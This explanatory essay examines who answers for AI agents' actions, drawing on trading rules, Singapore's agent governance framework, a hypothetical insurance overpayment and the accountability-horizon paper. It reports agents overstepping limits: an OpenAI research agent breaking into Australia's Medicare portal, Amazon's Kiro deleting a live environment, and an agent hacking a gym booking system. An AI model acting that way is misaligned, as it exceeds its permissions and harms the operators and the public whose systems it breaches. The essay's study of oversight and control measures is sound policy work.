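The EU's AI Act does not currently class AI trading systems as high-risk, so its duty to assign a human overseer doesn't apply to them. Trading law fills much of that gap by requiring limits, monitoring and a stop control.

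### How much of this would work for AI agents

Hard limits are the easiest part to apply to AI agents. A hospital's purchasing agent, for example, might be allowed to spend up to £5,000 on an order and £40,000 a day. If a fault made it repeatedly order £4,800 of gloves, each order would be within the first limit, but the daily limit would stop it after eight orders. The payment system should enforce both limits so that the agent cannot change them. The same reasoning underlies the rule that a broker, not its customer, must control the limits on trading.

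Trading orders are unusually well suited to such limits. Each has a fixed format, with a named share, a quantity and usually a price, so a simple program can calculate how much money is at stake. Each also has to pass through a regulated broker, so the firm can check them all in one place. An agent, by contrast, may send emails, edit records and give other people access to files, using a different system for each. If the hospital's agent emails a supplier to cancel a contract for oxygen valves, no spending limit applies because the agent spends nothing. The hospital could restrict how many emails the agent sends, but one email is enough to cancel the contract. Requiring approval for any message that changes a contract would be safer, though someone would first have to work out how to recognise such messages.

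Agents also need a stop control, but it will usually achieve less than it does in trading. An exchange keeps a list of orders that have not yet traded and can cancel them on request. An agent that works across many systems has no such list, a problem Singapore's framework for agents discusses. Stopping the purchasing agent won't recall the email it sent, and may leave an order paid for but missing from the stock records. The hospital would have to decide in advance who finds and corrects these half-finished tasks.

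Registration would be the hardest feature to copy for AI agents. FINRA can require a trading developer to register because she works for a broker that it already oversees. Many people shape an AI agent, including the hospital manager who writes its instructions, and registering all of them would be unreasonable. The closest equivalent to a trading algorithm's designer may be the person who decides which systems the agent can use and what it may do in each. At the hospital, whoever allowed the purchasing agent to send emails should have to explain why it needed that access.

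## Singapore's framework for AI agents: responsibility along a chain of actions

An AI agent may use several companies' systems for a single task, so a mistake at one company can cause damage at another. Singapore has published guidance on who should answer for such mistakes. The Infocomm Media Development Authority (IMDA), a government agency, wrote the guidance, and Singapore's digital minister, Josephine Teo, launched it in Davos on 22 January 2026. Her ministry's announcement, MDDI's *Singapore Launches New Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), describes it as the first framework to include a comprehensive guide to deploying agents responsibly. The current version, IMDA's *Model AI Governance Framework for Agentic AI* (2026), includes revisions made in May after feedback from more than 60 companies.

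Compliance with the framework is voluntary, but organisations remain legally accountable for what their agents do, as Conventus Law's *Singapore Introduces New Model AI Governance Framework For Agentic AI* explains. A bank that ignored the framework would still have to obey any binding rules of its financial regulator. The framework has no penalties of its own, so any consequences for an employee who neglects the duties it describes have to come from her employer, a court or a regulator with other powers.

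### From planning to daily use

The framework has four parts. The first is to assess and limit the risks before building an agent, such as one that settles household claims for an insurer. An agent that can only read claims is less dangerous than one that can change them, and a payment is harder to reverse than a calendar entry. IMDA prefers limits enforced by software, such as giving the agent no access to a payment tool, because an agent may ignore a limit that appears only in its instructions.

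Dayos, a software company in one of IMDA's case studies, scored each type of internal IT request by how bad a mistake would be, whether anyone could undo it and whether a person could realistically review each step. The agent handles 60 per cent of requests, including password resets, without an engineer, and a reviewer regularly audits a selection of them. For another 30 per cent, the agent diagnoses the fault and an engineer approves the repair. The agent doesn't work on the remaining 10 per cent, which include security changes.

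The second part concerns human accountability, and the third covers technical controls. In the third, IMDA recommends that organisations test whole sequences of steps, release agents gradually and keep monitoring them. It also recommends testing agents together, because agents that each pass their own tests may still behave unpredictably as a group.

The fourth part is about users. Customers should know what the agent is allowed to do and which person to contact if it malfunctions. The insurer's employees who work with the agent need training, and they need to keep their old skills so they can still settle claims by hand when it breaks down.

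### What "meaningfully accountable" means

IMDA advises organisations to "make humans meaningfully accountable" but gives no one-sentence definition of the phrase. Its advice amounts to deciding in advance who is responsible for what, then making sure the people who oversee agents can still do so effectively.

IMDA suggests that organisations divide the work among four groups. Senior leaders decide what agents may be used for, which data the agents can access and how staff should escalate problems. Product teams design, test and monitor the agents. Cybersecurity teams set the basic protections and try to break them. Users follow the rules, attend training and report faults.

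This division of labour is sensible, but it assigns duties mostly to teams, so a regulator can't expect one person to explain a decision. The accountancy firm PwC Singapore came closer to naming a person when it built an agent system to draft reports. Each use of the system has an owner, who confirms that the use is appropriate and remains accountable for responsible use and human oversight. Other teams assess the risks and build the software, and the people who use a draft must check and approve it.

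IMDA distinguishes the deployer and its users from the companies that develop models, run agent platforms, supply tools and build the finished systems. One company may have several of these roles. The deployer should settle in its contracts who is responsible for matters such as security and data protection. It should also ask suppliers to provide records of what their agents did and a separate identity for each agent. If a supplier can't provide these, the deployer should consider alternatives or limit what the agent can do, for instance by keeping it away from sensitive data.

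A large bank can probably negotiate such terms, but a small insurer that buys a standard product may have to accept the supplier's contract unchanged. The insurer would then have to either limit what it uses the agent for or not use one.

### Choosing what a person approves

IMDA accepts that people can't continuously oversee every agent. If the insurer's agent takes 10,000 actions a day and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each, the reviews take about 83 hours, which is more than ten people could finish in an eight-hour day without a break. The same difficulty arises when Article 14 of the EU's AI Act is applied to agents.

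IMDA recommends human approval at significant checkpoints. These include high-stakes decisions, such as final decisions in healthcare, and irreversible actions, such as deleting data, sending messages or making payments. Unusual behaviour should also trigger a check, for example when an agent picks a delivery route twice as long as the median. Users may add their own checkpoints, such as purchases above a certain price.

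If 2 per cent of the insurer's 10,000 actions reached a checkpoint, spending five minutes on each would take about 17 hours in total, which three reviewers could manage. But almost every successful claim ends in a payment, and IMDA counts payments as irreversible. If the agent made 2,000 payments a day, reviewing each for five minutes would take about 167 hours, twice as long as glancing at all 10,000 actions. The insurer would have to let small payments through without approval, and someone would have to set the limit, a decision that matters more than most of the individual approvals.

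IMDA also wants approval requests to be short and clear about the risk. The technology company Tencent, for example, has its coding agent explain complicated commands in plain language before an engineer approves them. For the riskiest actions, IMDA wants the reviewer to give a written justification.

IMDA suggests checking whether reviewers are paying attention by tracking how often they reject or change an agent's actions and how long they take. Both measures are useful warning signs, but the European experiment with recruiters and lenders showed that people can overrule software often and still do it badly. If no supervisor can be reached, IMDA advises blocking the action by default.

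### Tying an agent to a person

When an employee logs in to a claims system and changes something, the system records her name. IMDA wants organisations to make agents' actions traceable in the same way by giving each agent a unique identity that other systems can verify cryptographically. The organisation should keep these identities and their permissions in a central list, and remove those it no longer needs. It should also record whether an agent was acting independently or for a particular person.

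An agent's permissions should be narrow, limited in time and normally not transferable. As a rule of thumb, a user shouldn't be able to give an agent more authority than she has. If a claims handler can approve payments of up to S$3,000, an agent acting for her shouldn't approve one of S$9,000. IMDA also wants a clear record of each delegation.

These rules don't always lead to a named person. IMDA would let an organisation tie an agent's identity to a human user, a department or another agent that supervises it. If the insurer registers its agent to "Claims", an investigator won't know whom in that department to ask. If it registers the agent to a supervising agent, she has to find out who is responsible for the supervising agent.

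IMDA also admits that current identity systems aren't ready for complicated arrangements. Most are designed for one user with a fixed set of permissions. They work poorly when an agent serves several people with different permissions, or when it creates other agents to do parts of the job. Suppose a senior handler may read medical reports and a trainee may not. An agent that serves both has to keep track of whose question it is answering, and so does any agent it creates.

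### A S$9,100 air conditioner

A hypothetical insurance claim shows how quickly responsibility can become hard to trace. A policyholder emails an insurer in Singapore to claim for an air conditioner destroyed by a power surge. She attaches a photo of the S$1,900 receipt.

The insurer's agent misreads one character of the model number. It looks up the replacement price in another company's database, which correctly returns S$9,100 for the large commercial unit the agent asked about. The agent enters S$9,100 in the claims record, marks the price as verified and sends a payment request to a payment company's agent, which pays the policyholder. She should have received S$1,900, so the insurer has overpaid her by S$7,200.

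The insurer's claims manager had let the agent settle claims below S$10,000 without approval.

| Step | Credentials | What the log shows, and where | Who could have stopped it | What that person could have known |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Agent reads the email | The claims department's mailbox account | Mail system: the department's account opened the message. Agent's log: the wrong model number | The claims handler on duty | The correct model and price, if she had opened the receipt |
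| Agent looks up the price | A key that the insurer's analysts obtained two years earlier | Database company: the key, the time and the model number | The head of the analysts, by withdrawing the key | That an agent was using the key, but not that it had misread the receipt |
| Agent updates the claim | The handler's own login, which she had connected to the agent | Claims system: the handler changed the price | The handler, if the system had alerted her | That the price was almost five times the amount on the receipt |
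| Agent requests payment | A certificate that identifies the insurer | Payment company: the insurer requested S$9,100 for this claim | The claims manager, by setting a lower limit | That agents misread some receipts and that few home air conditioners cost S$9,100 |
| Payment company's agent pays | The payment company's bank login | Bank: the payment company paid the policyholder | The payment company's operations manager | That the request matched the claims record, but not what the receipt said |

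An investigator who starts at the bank finds the payment company's name, and the payment company's log leads to the insurer. The insurer's claims system lists the handler as the person who entered S$9,100, though she may have been at lunch at the time. She had connected her login to the agent months earlier because the setup screen required it, so the record makes it look as if she invented the price. An entry that named the agent and showed that it was using the handler's authority would have prevented this.

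Everyone who came after the third step could only compare the payment with a record that was already wrong, so a second agent at the payment company could have checked the request repeatedly and still found that it matched. IMDA warns about this kind of compounding error. In its example, an invented stock figure leads later steps to order far too much or too little.

A checkpoint before the payment might not have helped either. If the approval request read "Air conditioner, S$9,100, price verified", a busy reviewer would probably have approved it. She would have needed to see the S$1,900 receipt beside it.

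The claims manager has the most to explain. She couldn't have foreseen this particular misreading, but she could have expected an agent that reads photographs to misread some. A rule that held any payment above the receipt total would have caught the error without a human review. Whoever designed the setup screen should explain why the log contained the name of someone who had done nothing.

As with the hospital's purchasing agent, stopping the insurer's agent would not undo what it had already done. To stop the payment, the handler would have to reach someone at the payment company before the money left. IMDA recommends that organisations plan how to take a faulty agent offline and what to fall back on, but the insurer can plan only for its own part of the chain.

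The claim passed through five systems: the mailbox, the price database, the claims system, the payment company and the bank. Suppose each system correctly links an action to whoever started it 95 per cent of the time, and that their failures are independent. The chance that all five links are correct is then 0.95⁵, or about 77 per cent. Out of 2,000 claims a day, about 450 would have at least one missing or incorrect link.

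Real failures may not be independent. The share of claims that remain traceable could range from 75 per cent, if no two systems lost track of the same claim, to 95 per cent, if all five lost track of the same ones. If failures were independent, each system would need to keep track of about 99 per cent of claims for 95 per cent to be traceable along the whole chain, and the insurer controls only two of the five systems.

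### What identifiers, records and limits can fix

A unique identifier for the agent would have cleared the handler. It would also have let the database company see that an agent was using the analysts' key, if the company's system could record that. But an identifier only distinguishes one piece of software from another, so it wouldn't show who decided that this agent could spend S$10,000.

Recorded delegation goes further because it preserves that decision. One of IMDA's case studies describes a payroll agent at Terminal 3, a data privacy company in Hong Kong. Before each monthly run, the human resources director issues a digital credential that sets out which employee records the agent can use, the rules for expenses and the most it can pay in total. Hardware blocks any action outside those terms, and a tamper-proof log records every step, including the blocked ones. (Terminal 3 sells this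 kind of infrastructure, and the case study gives no results.)

If something goes wrong with the payroll, the director can't claim she never approved the agent's authority. But signing a credential every month can become as automatic as clicking "OK", and nobody can tell from the log whether she thought about the limits. The record may also not extend beyond the company. The insurer's claims manager could sign a similar credential for her agent, but she has no say over what the payment company's agent may do or whether it passes part of the job to a third agent.

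Narrow permissions reduce the damage whether or not anyone reads the logs. A limit of S$2,500 for household appliances would have stopped the S$9,100 payment. It would not have stopped the agent from misreading the receipt as one for a S$2,400 model, and a limit low enough to catch that would send thousands of correct claims to reviewers. Permissions can also limit which systems an agent can use. By default, the pharmaceutical company MSD confines agents that come with a supplier's software to that supplier's system. A similar rule at the insurer would have separated the two agents, but it would also have lost much of the time they save.

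A register of decision rights would list who may delegate each kind of decision to an agent, and on what terms. For example, it might allow only the claims manager to let an agent pay for household appliances, up to S$2,500 each, and require her to review the limit every quarter. IMDA's central list of agents is useful, but it records what each agent can do and not necessarily who was entitled to allow it. The maps of responsibilities that British banks keep for their senior managers are closer to such a register.

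The register would still miss decisions that nobody recognised as decisions. The analysts obtained their key to study prices, and an engineer later reused it for the agent because it worked. Neither would have thought to add an entry. The register would also go out of date whenever someone changed jobs, and it would cover only one company in a chain of several.

### The responsibility cascade

Without such arrangements, people can pass the question of who is responsible down the whole chain, in what is called a responsibility cascade. The handler says the agent entered the price, and the claims manager says the agent had verified it. The database company says it gave the right price for the model in the query, and the payment company says it paid what the insurer requested. All of these answers are true, but the investigator still can't explain the loss of S$7,200.

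Even before anything goes wrong, the cascade leads each party to check less because another appears to be checking. The claims manager is comfortable with a high limit because the agent checks prices, and the payment company accepts large requests because it assumes the insurer has controls.

Describing the agent as a colleague makes the excuses easier. An article on AIhub argues that mistaking software's functional independence for moral agency lets people deflect responsibility, and that the myth of autonomy hides human labour while exposing the workers who do it to liability. The handler is in that position, since the insurer may boast that its agent settles claims by itself while her name is in the log.

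Someone may still owe an answer, even though the cascade explains why nobody volunteers one. Thompson's method of examining each excuse separately works fairly well here. The database company has a good excuse because it could not have known about the receipt. The claims manager has a poor one because she decided what the agent could do with a price it had "verified" without asking what the verification involved.

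### When the shares don't add up

*The Accountability Horizon* (Tibebu and Shemtaga, 2026) makes the stronger claim that for some combinations of people and AI agents, there is no acceptable way to divide responsibility, however good the records are.

The argument uses two measures of an agent's autonomy, each between 0 and 1. Executive autonomy is the probability that the agent acts outside the range its human supervisor would approve. Epistemic autonomy measures how uncertain someone who knew the supervisor's beliefs would still be about the agent's beliefs. The agent's compound autonomy is the product of the two, so an agent that scores 0.8 on the first and 0.5 on the second has a compound autonomy of 0.4.

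They then divide responsibility for each type of outcome into shares, which must meet four conditions:

- **Attributability:** only those whose actions affected the outcome receive a share.
- **Foreseeability:** nobody's share exceeds the probability of the outcome, given what they did and what they knew at the time.
- **Non-vacuity:** at least one share is larger than some minimum.
- **Completeness:** the shares add up to 1.

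The problem arises in a loop, where people and agents keep reacting to one another. Let *n* be the number of people and agents in the smallest such loop, and *a* the lowest compound autonomy of any agent in a loop of this kind. Tibebu and Shemtaga argue that nobody in the loop can foresee an outcome it produces with a probability above 1 − *a*, because every prediction depends on an agent whose behaviour is partly hidden. Each share is therefore at most 1 − *a*, and all the shares together are at most *n*(1 − *a*). They can't add up to 1 if

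*n*(1 − *a*) < 1, which is the same as *a* > 1 − 1/*n*.

The value 1 − 1/*n* is the "accountability horizon". For a loop of three it is about 0.67. If *a* is 0.7, the shares add up to at most 0.9, so at least a tenth of the responsibility belongs to nobody. Audits don't help unless they also make the agents more predictable, which lowers *a*. When *a* is above the horizon, an organisation has to reduce its agents' autonomy, leave some responsibility unassigned, or assign it to people who did not cause the outcome or could not foresee it.

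In Tibebu and Shemtaga's examples, a hospital system scores 0.175, well below its horizon of 0.67, while a trading system comes close at 0.621. They chose these scores for illustration. They also tested the formula on 3,000 randomly generated systems and found no exceptions. They acknowledge that this confirms the model is internally consistent but doesn't show that it describes real organisations.

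The theorem doesn't apply to the air conditioner claim because the work flowed in one direction. But if the agent adapted to the handler's corrections during the day while she relied on its suggestions, the two would form a loop with a horizon of 0.5. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest preventing agents from adapting to their reviewers within the same round of decisions. The insurer could still follow IMDA's advice to learn from users' corrections by saving them for a later update.

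The weakest assumption is the foreseeability condition, because it caps responsibility for a harm at the probability of that harm. If a man loads one bullet into a six-chamber revolver, spins the cylinder, points it at a stranger and pulls the trigger, the gun has a one in six chance of firing. If the stranger is killed, the condition gives the man at most a sixth of the responsibility for the death. Most people would hold him fully responsible for taking the risk.

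The same rule can leave responsibility unassigned even without loops or autonomous agents. Suppose five people process claims in sequence with ordinary software, and all of them know that one claim in 100 goes wrong. Each can bear at most 1 per cent of the responsibility for an error, which leaves at least 95 per cent unassigned. Tibebu and Shemtaga hold that responsibility can always be fully divided in one-way chains, but they assume that the participants' foresight adds up to at least 100 per cent, which is false for rare accidents.

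Whether someone can predict an outcome also depends on how one describes it. The claims manager can't predict that the agent will overpay for this air conditioner, but if it overpays on one claim in 100 and handles 2,000 a day, she can be practically certain that it will overpay somebody today.

Even below the horizon, most of the responsibility can fall to software, because the model lets AI agents hold shares. In a loop of one person and two agents with *a* at 0.6, the shares can add up to 1, but the person's share is at most 0.4. At least 60 per cent of the responsibility therefore goes to software that can't explain itself to anyone or suffer a penalty.

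Finally, the claims manager and the payment company's operations manager can each owe a complete explanation of their own decisions, so accountability doesn't have to be divided into shares. Courts already do something similar with damages when they hold each of several defendants liable for the whole of a harm. Tibebu and Shemtaga cite this as a precedent for arrangements above the horizon and leave the details to later work, but it is just as useful below the horizon. Their theorem is a reason to be careful with loops, which people do find hard to predict, but it doesn't show that nobody can fairly answer for what happens in one.

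### British regulators and the organisation that answers

In Britain, four regulators have started from the organisation in dealing with AI agents. The Competition and Markets Authority, the FCA, the ICO and the communications regulator Ofcom work together through the Digital Regulation Cooperation Forum (DRCF). On 30 October 2026 they published a joint statement on personal AI agents. *Protecting people and businesses in an agentic economy* (DRCF, 2026) describes the statement as an outline of how existing law applies to these agents and how the regulators will cooperate as use grows. The DRCF then wrote to ministers on 16 November about what the regulators expect of firms launching such products (DRCF, 2026).

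The forum had considered the problem of many hands in March, in DRCF's *The Future of Agentic AI* (2026). Digital Watch's summary, which has the same title, reports the forum's view that model providers should contribute monitoring and emergency controls, system providers should adapt these to the setting, and deployers should oversee the agent in use. It also reports the forum's warning that no British regulator will accept "my agent did it" as a defence, because an organisation's legal duties stay the same however autonomous its agent is. The forum's paper carries a notice that it does not indicate any regulator's policy, but the ICO's Richard Nevinson has made much the same point about autonomy and compliance.

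If the insurer were British, this approach would make it answer for the S$9,100 payment because it chose to use the agent. The payment company would also have to answer for the agent it deployed. If the policyholder's own assistant had written the email and typed the wrong model number, the regulators would also have to consider the firm that supplied that assistant. Making every deployer answer for its own agent works well when one agent clearly failed, but it is less helpful when each agent did what its deployer intended and their combined actions produced the wrong payment.

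The approach also leaves open which person inside the insurer should explain the S$10,000 limit. In finance, the FCA could ask the senior manager for that area, whose obligations also cover agents, according to Professional Adviser's *FCA warning on agentic AI* (2026). A furniture shop that used a similar agent for refunds would be just as responsible for a wrong payment. But it has no approved senior managers, and a regulator could fine the shop without learning who set the limit.

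## Two agent incidents: the Australian Medicare portal and Amazon's cloud outage

No regulator had required OpenAI or Amazon to name a person accountable for the agents involved in two recent incidents. In June 2026, an OpenAI agent broke into an Australian government data portal. Six months earlier, Amazon's coding agent, Kiro, contributed to an outage at its cloud business, Amazon Web Services (AWS). OpenAI apologised for the breach, and Amazon attributed the outage to an unnamed user. Public accounts of the incidents don't identify who decided what either agent was allowed to do.

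### Eighty-three days

Medicare is Australia's public health insurance scheme. Services Australia, the agency responsible for it, runs an online portal for Medicare statistics. On 23 November the government released almost 100 pages of emails and text messages about the breach. Information Age's *Inside OpenAI's Medicare breach* (2026) arranged them by date, and the table combines them with later public statements.

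| Date in 2026 (Australian time) | Event |
|---|---|
| 19 June | The agent tries and fails to get non-public data from a national health institute, then breaks into the Medicare portal |
| By 12 August | OpenAI's security team records the breach internally |
| 10 September | OpenAI emails Services Australia |
| 11 September | Services Australia's staff notice the email |
| 15 September | They confirm that the portal has a weakness |
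| About 19 September | The prime minister's office and national cybersecurity officials find out |
| By 24 September | The government tells the public |
| 29 September | OpenAI publishes an apology |
| 10 November | The government accepts 18 recommendations from a review |

The agent was an internal one, researching medical spending without the usual safeguards of OpenAI's public models. OpenAI's security team found the breach only when it searched the records of billions of training and evaluation runs. The company took at least 29 more days to tell Services Australia, and it wrote to an inbox meant for tip-offs from the public, where the email sat for about 36 hours.

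The agent accessed public and non-public files, according to *OpenAI Agent Hacks Australian Medicare Portal* (Coker, 2026). OpenAI told Services Australia it had found no evidence that the agent reached patient-level records or personal information, deleted data, or retained access. The *Guardian* reported that the agent also accessed three other systems, according to Bot Mutiny's blog post *Australia to Require AI Incident Reporting and Weigh Criminal Law Changes* (2026).

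The Australian prime minister, Anthony Albanese, complained in September that OpenAI had taken "way too long" to reveal the breach (Kobie, 2026, *Australian prime minister says it took 'way too long'*). In November he called the direct implications minor but the incident "completely unacceptable", and said he had told OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, so at the time (Information Age, 2026, *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach*).

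The Department of the Prime Minister and Cabinet (PM&C) led the official review. Its *Rapid Review into Australian Government arrangements for an AI‑driven cyber incident* found the timing and method of OpenAI's disclosure inadequate, but described the company's later cooperation as constructive. It also criticised the government's own procedures, which officials had designed for malicious attacks. Nobody was sure how unusual the incident was, so the wider government was slow to consider what it meant for policy.

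### Who at OpenAI, or in Canberra, could answer?

The obvious person to ask is whoever gave the agent its task, if a person did. With billions of runs, OpenAI presumably generates many tasks automatically. An employee who wrote this one would have understood the request, which was harmless, but might have known nothing about the agent's missing safeguards. She probably couldn't have intervened either, because nobody can watch billions of runs. The breach happened in the late morning in California, between about 4 and 5 a.m. in eastern Australia. OpenAI's California staff would have been at work, yet the company took nearly eight weeks to find it. OpenAI could discipline the employee, but it would be hard to say what she had done wrong.

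The head of the team that ran the agent has more to explain. Someone in that position could decide whether to give an agent without the usual safeguards access to live government websites. She could also have arranged for software to pause any run that tried to get into a closed system. The agent had already tried to get non-public data from the health institute, so an automatic pause at that point would have protected the Medicare portal. She only needed to foresee that an agent looking for data might try to get past a barrier, not which portal it would break into.

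The team's head could face much the same sanctions as the employee. OpenAI could dismiss her, but no regulator had approved her for the job and none could ban her from it. A criminal case would also be difficult, because hacking offences generally depend on what a person intended or knew, and OpenAI has said the breach was unintentional.

An executive would have known less about the agent but had more power over what happened next. Once the security team had recorded the breach, people at OpenAI knew what had happened and could have telephoned the Australian government. Matthias's responsibility gap concerns machine behaviour that nobody could predict or control, so it doesn't excuse a delay by people. If the security team told an executive in August and she let the matter wait, the delay was her decision. If nobody told her about a breach of a foreign government's system, she should explain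 why.

OpenAI's chief strategy officer, Jason Kwon, apologised to an Australian parliamentary inquiry, according to Bot Mutiny. This gave parliament someone to question, but the apology did not establish that Kwon had made the decisions he was apologising for. No penalty followed from his answers.

Services Australia, which operated the portal, had a suitable official to answer for it. Its chief information security officer, Garrett McDonald, is named in the released documents, while Information Age's account of the same days refers only to OpenAI's "security team". McDonald presumably had the authority to have the portal repaired, and ministers could ask him why it was vulnerable. It is fair to expect him to explain the weakness and the 36 hours the email went unread, but not to answer for the agent, because he had no means of seeing its instructions or stopping its run.

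The team's head seems the best person to name as accountable for the breach, and an executive for the late disclosure. One person named for both would have needed authority over how OpenAI's researchers ran agents and what the company told governments. That person would probably have been quite senior and would have depended on the research team to understand the agent, as a bank's senior manager depends on her staff.

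### What Australia proposes

The government plans a new AI safety regulator that could impose "significant penalties" on companies. Developers would have to maintain security controls throughout development, manage serious risks, allow independent evaluation of their models and report incidents quickly. The government intends to introduce the legislation in 2027.

The reporting duty would address the clearest failure, which was OpenAI's delay in reporting the breach after discovering it. Under a law requiring companies to report a breach within 72 hours of discovery, OpenAI, which had recorded this one by 12 August, would have had to report it by 15 August at the latest, 26 days before it did. The deadline would not have shortened the 54 days before 12 August, when OpenAI hadn't noticed the breach. Because the deadline runs from discovery, it could even reward a company for not looking, so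 the duty to report needs a duty to monitor alongside it.

The review also asked officials to consider changing the criminal law. One option is a "failure to prevent" offence for companies that develop a model that engages in harmful conduct and fail to take reasonable steps to prevent the harm. Dynamic Business' *Australia could be first to criminalise AI companies that cause harm* describes this as a world first. The home affairs minister, Tony Burke, said nobody should be able to argue that they "didn't know the computer was loaded".

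An offence like this would suit the Medicare case in one respect, because prosecutors wouldn't have to show that anyone at OpenAI wanted the agent to break in. They could ask why an agent without the usual safeguards could reach the internet and why its failed attempt at the health institute didn't trigger a pause. But they would have to show "harm", and the prime minister has already called the direct effects minor.

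As worded, the offence applies to "the company", so the head of the team and the executive would be witnesses rather than defendants. Another option, criminal penalties for "egregious regulatory non-compliance", doesn't specify who would face them, so parliament could apply them to individuals. Bot Mutiny quotes Toby Walsh, an Australian AI researcher, as telling the *Guardian* that the companies are so rich that it is "almost impossible to fine them enough", and that the people in charge should be criminally liable.

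The argument against Walsh's proposal is that it would give executives a reason to search less for breaches, because they could go to prison for what they found. Australia learned of this breach because OpenAI went looking for it. The review recognised a version of this problem and suggested protections for developers who disclose incidents, modelled on existing limits on how the government uses information that companies share about cyberattacks.

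Australia could avoid most of the conflict by making an individual responsible for reporting incidents but not for the incidents themselves. A developer would nominate an executive, who would face a personal penalty if she knew of a serious incident and reported it late, or if she had set up no way to hear about one. Britain's self-driving car law similarly makes a nominated individual responsible for safety information but not for the driving. Under such a rule, the safest choice for an executive in OpenAI's position would have been to tell the Australian government in August. But the rule would not apply to the person who let the agent run without its safeguards.

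Even then, the executive might live in California and never visit Australia. The government could fine the company's Australian business or restrict its access to the market, but pursuing a person abroad is slower and may depend on another government's cooperation. A law could require the nominated executive to be based in Australia, but the company might then choose a local manager with no authority over its research, which would make her a moral crumple zone.

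### Being questioned about an AI system

Regulators elsewhere were also questioning AI companies that autumn. *Companies responsible for decisions made by 'autonomous' AI, says ICO* (Hodge, 2026) reported on 9 October that Britain's ICO had strongly warned companies that they remain responsible for protecting personal data even when an AI system acts autonomously. When a regulator questions a company on that basis, the company can usually choose who writes the reply, and it may choose a lawyer who had nothing to do with the system.

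The US Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces consumer protection law, has demanded testimony from individuals at AI companies. In mid-October it confirmed that it had issued subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI, CBS News reported in *FTC issues subpoenas to Anthropic and OpenAI over safety incidents* (2026). It reportedly wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards and privacy policies. Later that month it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives and said that people at other AI companies had received similar demands, according to Axios in *The FTC is demanding Anthropic execs testify in expanding AI safety probe* (2026).

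An executive who is ordered to testify must explain what happened. Even if she truthfully describes a reckless decision, she faces no consequence unless the agency brings a case against her or her employer acts on her testimony. She can be prosecuted if she lies, but that prosecution would be for the lie, not for the AI system's behaviour. She may also have been called because she attended a relevant meeting, while the colleague with real authority was not called.

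The FTC sometimes binds executives personally as well as their companies. In 2023 it finalised an order against Drizly, an American alcohol delivery company, and its chief executive, James Cory Rellas, over a data breach. The FTC had objected that Rellas never hired a senior executive to take charge of data security. The order did not fine him, but it imposed a duty that a penalty on Drizly could not. If he goes on to run another company that collects data on more than 25,000 people, he must set up a security programme there.

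As of early December, the demands for testimony on AI had not led to a comparable order, so the executives had been questioned but not yet held accountable.

### Kiro and the engineer's permissions

Kiro can write code and change running systems on an engineer's behalf. In February 2026 the *Financial Times* reported that AWS engineers had let it change a system in mid-December, and that a 13-hour interruption followed. Four people familiar with the matter told the newspaper that Kiro had chosen to delete and recreate the environment it was working in.

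Amazon said the cause was "user error, not AI error". It said the engineer had broader permissions than expected because access controls were misconfigured, and that the same problem could have arisen with any developer tool or a manual change. It added that, by default, Kiro requests authorisation before acting. The interruption affected only the service customers use to analyse their cloud spending, in one region of mainland China.

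The two accounts largely agree about what happened, but each emphasizes only one of two necessary causes. Employees told the *Financial Times* that AI tools received the same permissions as the engineer using them, and that the change had not needed a second person's approval. So the agent chose the destructive step, and the engineer's permissions allowed it to carry the step out. Both causes were necessary because the deletion would have failed with narrower permissions, and the excessive permissions would have done no harm that day if the agent had chosen a small repair.

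Amazon is right that a person with those permissions could have done the same damage, but the risk also depends on how often a person or an agent would do it. As an invented example, suppose engineers with excessive permissions make 5,000 changes a week. If they choose a disastrous step once in a million changes, the company can expect an outage about every four years, but if an agent working at the same rate of changes chooses one once in 10,000, the company can expect an outage every two weeks. The same permissions could therefore be a tolerable risk for people and an intolerable one for agents.

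"User error" also covers several possible mistakes by different people. The engineer may have approved Kiro's plan without reading it or turned off the request for authorisation. Someone else may have given her role too much access. A manager may have decided that agents should inherit all of an engineer's permissions. The engineer may not have known how much access she had, since the company described it as broader than expected. If so, she could have stopped the agent but didn't have the information she needed to judge the danger.

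The system's records would probably point to the engineer anyway, as with the claims handler whose login the insurance agent used. Someone who reads that a "user" caused the outage will tend to picture the engineer at the keyboard, not the person who designed the access rules.

Amazon said it had added safeguards after the December incident, including mandatory peer review for access to live systems. In March 2026, the *Financial Times* reported that, after a series of outages on its shopping site, Amazon would apply a stricter rule requiring junior and mid-level engineers to get a more senior engineer's sign-off on AI-assisted changes. Amazon disputed the report and said that only one of the incidents under discussion had involved an AI tool.

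A senior engineer who has to sign off on a change is closer to a suitable named person than anyone in the Medicare case. She can read the code, refuse to approve it and lose her job over a careless approval. But she must see the change before the agent makes it, and a code review would not catch an agent that acts directly on a live system, as Kiro reportedly did. She would need to see the proposed action, such as "delete this environment", and a list of the services that depend on that environment.

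She also needs enough time to review changes, unlike the insurance employee who had only 72 seconds for each decision. She might let routine changes through once they pass automated tests and concentrate on deletions. If she signed off on everything without reading it, her approval would only provide someone to blame after an incident.

### Can existing law reach the model developer?

OpenAI and Amazon both developed the agents they were using. Many companies instead build agents on another company's model, and Rossini argues that the law's gaps are most serious for them. *Liability Could Rein In Rogue AI Agents. Current Law Falls Short* (Weil, 2026) proposes three changes to make AI companies answer for their systems' conduct. Liability has become a more pressing question in the United States because the Trump administration has embraced it as a way to enforce AI safety. *Trump's AI Liability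 Push Opens Blame Game for Models Gone Rogue* (Eastland, 2026) reports that this is likely to lead to disputes over who pays.

Axios' *Making companies liable could rein in runaway AI* (2026) describes an incident that shows how the gap could arise. An Australian man wanted a place in a fitness class that was already full, so he asked his AI agent to find him one. The agent allegedly broke into the software that handled bookings and removed a customer who already had a place.

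Suppose the displaced customer sues, and one company sold the agent while another developed its model. The man can say that he only asked for a place and didn't ask the agent to break in. The company that sold the agent can say that it gave the agent a web browser and no instruction to hack anything. The developer may have the best evidence of whether the model tends to break into systems, and the best chance of correcting that tendency. But it has no contract with the customer and may never have heard of the gym. If she has to prove that the developer failed to take reasonable precautions, she needs test results that only the developer holds. Strict liability would remove the need to prove that failure, though she would still have to show that the model caused her loss.

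California's AB 316 prevents defendants from blaming an AI's autonomy. Srinivasan (2026) notes that it applies to those who developed a system as well as those who used it. The developer would lose that defence, but the customer would still have to prove the rest of her case. Srinivasan argues that lawmakers should require systems that make agents' actions traceable, before harms force the courts to improvise.

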